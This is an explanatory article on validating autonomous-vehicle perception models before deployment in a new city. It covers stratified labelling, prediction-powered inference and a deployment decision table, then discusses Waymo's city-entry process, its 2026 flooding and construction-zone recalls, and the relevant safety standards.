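Most of the labels in a random sample go to common conditions. Suppose 10% of the pedestrians in the target city appear at night, and the detector finds 90% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night. The table compares two ways of choosing 1,000 independent pedestrians to label.

| Sample | Margin by day | Margin at night | Margin overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 day, 100 night | ± 2.0 | ± 9.0 | ± 2.0 |
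| 500 day, 500 night | ± 2.6 | ± 4.0 | ± 2.4 |

The equal split more than halves the uncertainty at night and adds little elsewhere. To get the recall for the whole city, the team has to weight the two results by how common each condition is, which gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70%, or 88%. The unweighted average, 80%, would understate it.

The team can use the label-free checks to group frames by condition, then sample from each group. It might separate familiar frames from unfamiliar ones, or frames with construction workers from those without. Every frame in the target set must have a known, non-zero chance of being selected for labeling. If the team labels only the least familiar frames, it can measure how the model does on those frames but can't estimate the model's score for the whole city.

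### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A team can also combine its labels with an accuracy estimate for every frame. The predicted scores might come from an estimator such as LanePerf, or from comparing the model's output with that of a larger model that is too slow to run in the vehicle. Let fᵢ be the predicted score on frame i, yⱼ the true score on a labelled frame j, N the number of target frames and n the number of labelled ones. The combined estimate is

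(1/N) · Σᵢ fᵢ + (1/n) · Σⱼ (yⱼ − fⱼ).

The first term is the average prediction over the whole target set. The second corrects it by the average error on the labelled frames. For example, suppose the detector misses an average of 0.20 pedestrians per frame over 20,000 frames, according to the larger model's predictions. On 400 randomly chosen frames, the average is 0.18 according to the predictions but 0.30 according to the labels. The corrected estimate is 0.20 + (0.30 − 0.18) = 0.32. Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction, and a recent version for machine-learning predictions is called prediction-powered inference.

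Because the labels correct the predictions, consistently wrong predictions make the result less precise but don't bias it. If the predicted and true scores have a correlation of r, and the team scales the predictions optimally, it needs about 1 − r² times as many labels as it would without the predictions. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the number to 36%, but one of 0.3 only to 91%. LanePerf's rank correlation with the true lane scores was 0.73. If the ordinary correlation were the same, the team would need about half as many labelled segments.

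The formula works for any score that is an average over frames, such as missed pedestrians per frame. mAP isn't such an average, because it depends on how all the predicted boxes in the dataset rank by confidence, so the team would need a more complicated calculation for it.

### From results to a decision

The team should set its minimum for each class and condition before it sees the labelled results. In the table, a large estimated loss means a drop much larger than the estimator's usual error, which was about 4 to 6 points of mAP for PCR on vehicles.

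| Alarm from shift tests | Estimated loss | Labelled result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Small | Above the minimum in every condition | Deploy in the recorded conditions |
| No | Small | Below the minimum | Hold back; compare labelling rules and look for missed objects, then retrain |
| Yes | Small | Above the minimum in every condition | Deploy; treat the difference as harmless for this model |
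| Yes | Small or large | Below the minimum in one condition | Restrict the operational design domain to exclude it; collect data there |
| Yes | Large | Below the minimum in most conditions | Hold back; label target data, retrain, and test on new labels |
| Yes or no | Large | Above the minimum in every condition | Deploy; stop relying on the estimator for this kind of move |
| Yes or no | Small or large | Too few objects to tell | Buy more labels for that condition, or exclude it |

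The labelled result determines the action in every row. The team uses the label-free results earlier, to choose which city to try first and which frames to label. Those results can also justify holding a model back when the estimated loss is very large, as it might be for a detector trained on daytime images and used at night. Deployment requires labels, because without them the first two rows look the same.

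Restricting the operational design domain works only if the vehicle or the fleet's operators can tell when the excluded condition begins. This is fairly easy for darkness but much harder for a flash flood.

### How Waymo enters a new city

In its published accounts, Waymo tests a new place mainly by driving there. Waymo (2023) describes sending a small fleet, closed to the public, with human specialists driving at first. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company then compares its driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines its AI where necessary. The company reports that these peculiarities are becoming fewer with every city.

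*Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) reports that in Detroit, Waymo mapped the streets, adapted its software to local lighting and traffic arrangements, and spent months driving with monitors on board. It then removed the monitors, but at first only employees could ride. *From the road* (2026) describes the same employee-only stage for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. A new vehicle model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, was still driving with a specialist on board.

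Waymo decides on each deployment step separately. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company judges whether a specific configuration is ready for a specific deployment, and delays the step if the analysis reveals critical problems. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying it applies the same analysis to software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

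These accounts describe the performance of the whole driving system. They don't include detection scores by city or a test for distribution shift, so they don't establish whether Waymo uses label-free checks in its decisions. Supervised driving has an advantage over label-free checks because it can expose a failure nobody thought to test for, but it covers only the conditions that occur during the trial.

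A company can open driverless service in a city while still testing its vehicles in that city's winter conditions, as Waymo has done in Denver. Waymo says it will expand winter service only after validation, with clear guidelines about when its vehicles will operate in local conditions. In 2025 its director of product management told Boston officials that it had not yet validated driverless operation in snow or on standing snow, as the Denver Gazette (2025) reports. It has since opened in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. At the launch, the company didn't say whether the cars would drive in snow. In November 2026 it was still testing in winter conditions there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

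### The flooding recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. The company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, doesn't support the explanation that a perception model failed in unfamiliar weather.

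NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the vehicle detected potentially untraversable water on a 40 mph road and continued at reduced speed. It defines the defect as the vehicle's potential to "slow but not stop" after detecting such water on faster roads. The field for the cause is blank. The system may have misjudged the depth, which would be partly a perception error, or detected the danger correctly and responded wrongly. The regulator's summary, in NHTSA (2026), refers only to "the software".

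A comparison of unlabelled recordings would probably not have prevented the accident. Recordings from dry weeks in San Antonio contain no floods, and the vehicle had already detected the water.

Waymo first restricted its operational design domain. On the day of the accident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the filing in May.

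A month after the accident, Waymo vehicles got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets had flooded before the official flash-flood advisory went out, though it said such alerts are only one of its inputs (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was in a car that got stuck three times. She said it entered one flooded road at normal speed, which might mean it hadn't detected the water, but a passenger can't tell what the sensors registered. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main, which no forecast would predict.

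In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after vehicles stalled on flooded streets, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. The following week it paused again before the forecast storms arrived. Pausing early avoids having to recognise during a flood that conditions have passed what the vehicles can handle, but it makes the service unavailable in heavy rain.

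A second recall in 2026 does involve perception, at least in part. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers vehicles that drove at speed into motorway construction zones. It attributes this to the vehicles giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". In six incidents in Phoenix, vehicles failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The remedy included software that recognises construction zones better. The filing doesn't report whether the training data contained too few such zones, so this recall is not evidence of a distribution shift either.

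Waymo reported in September 2026 that its vehicles had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. That figure is consistent with the failures in floods and construction zones, because a handful of failures in a rare condition barely changes an average over so many miles. A team therefore needs a separate minimum performance level for each condition.

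### What the standards ask for

Four standards are relevant to the evidence a developer should have before deployment. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a detector can't cope with a scene. Developers who follow it look for hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 34503 provides a common structure for describing an operational design domain, including its roads, weather and traffic. A team can use that structure as a checklist and count its recordings for each condition, but the standard doesn't specify how much data is enough.

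ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and is the closest of the four to distribution shift. Developers have to specify and verify safety requirements for the dataset itself, including how well the data represent the intended conditions of use. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. The developer has to argue that its data and tests support that claim.

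None of the four appears to prescribe a particular statistical test for shift or a score that a perception model must reach in a new city. A developer could cite a two-sample test or a labelled sample as evidence under any of them, but would have to justify its own choice of method and threshold.

European law is stricter about the boundary of the domain. According to TNW, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 makes an automated driving system's environmental limits part of its type approval and requires the vehicle to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when it reaches them. Waymo plans to start service in Munich in late 2027, and to operate there in winter it will need an approval that covers Bavarian winter conditions.
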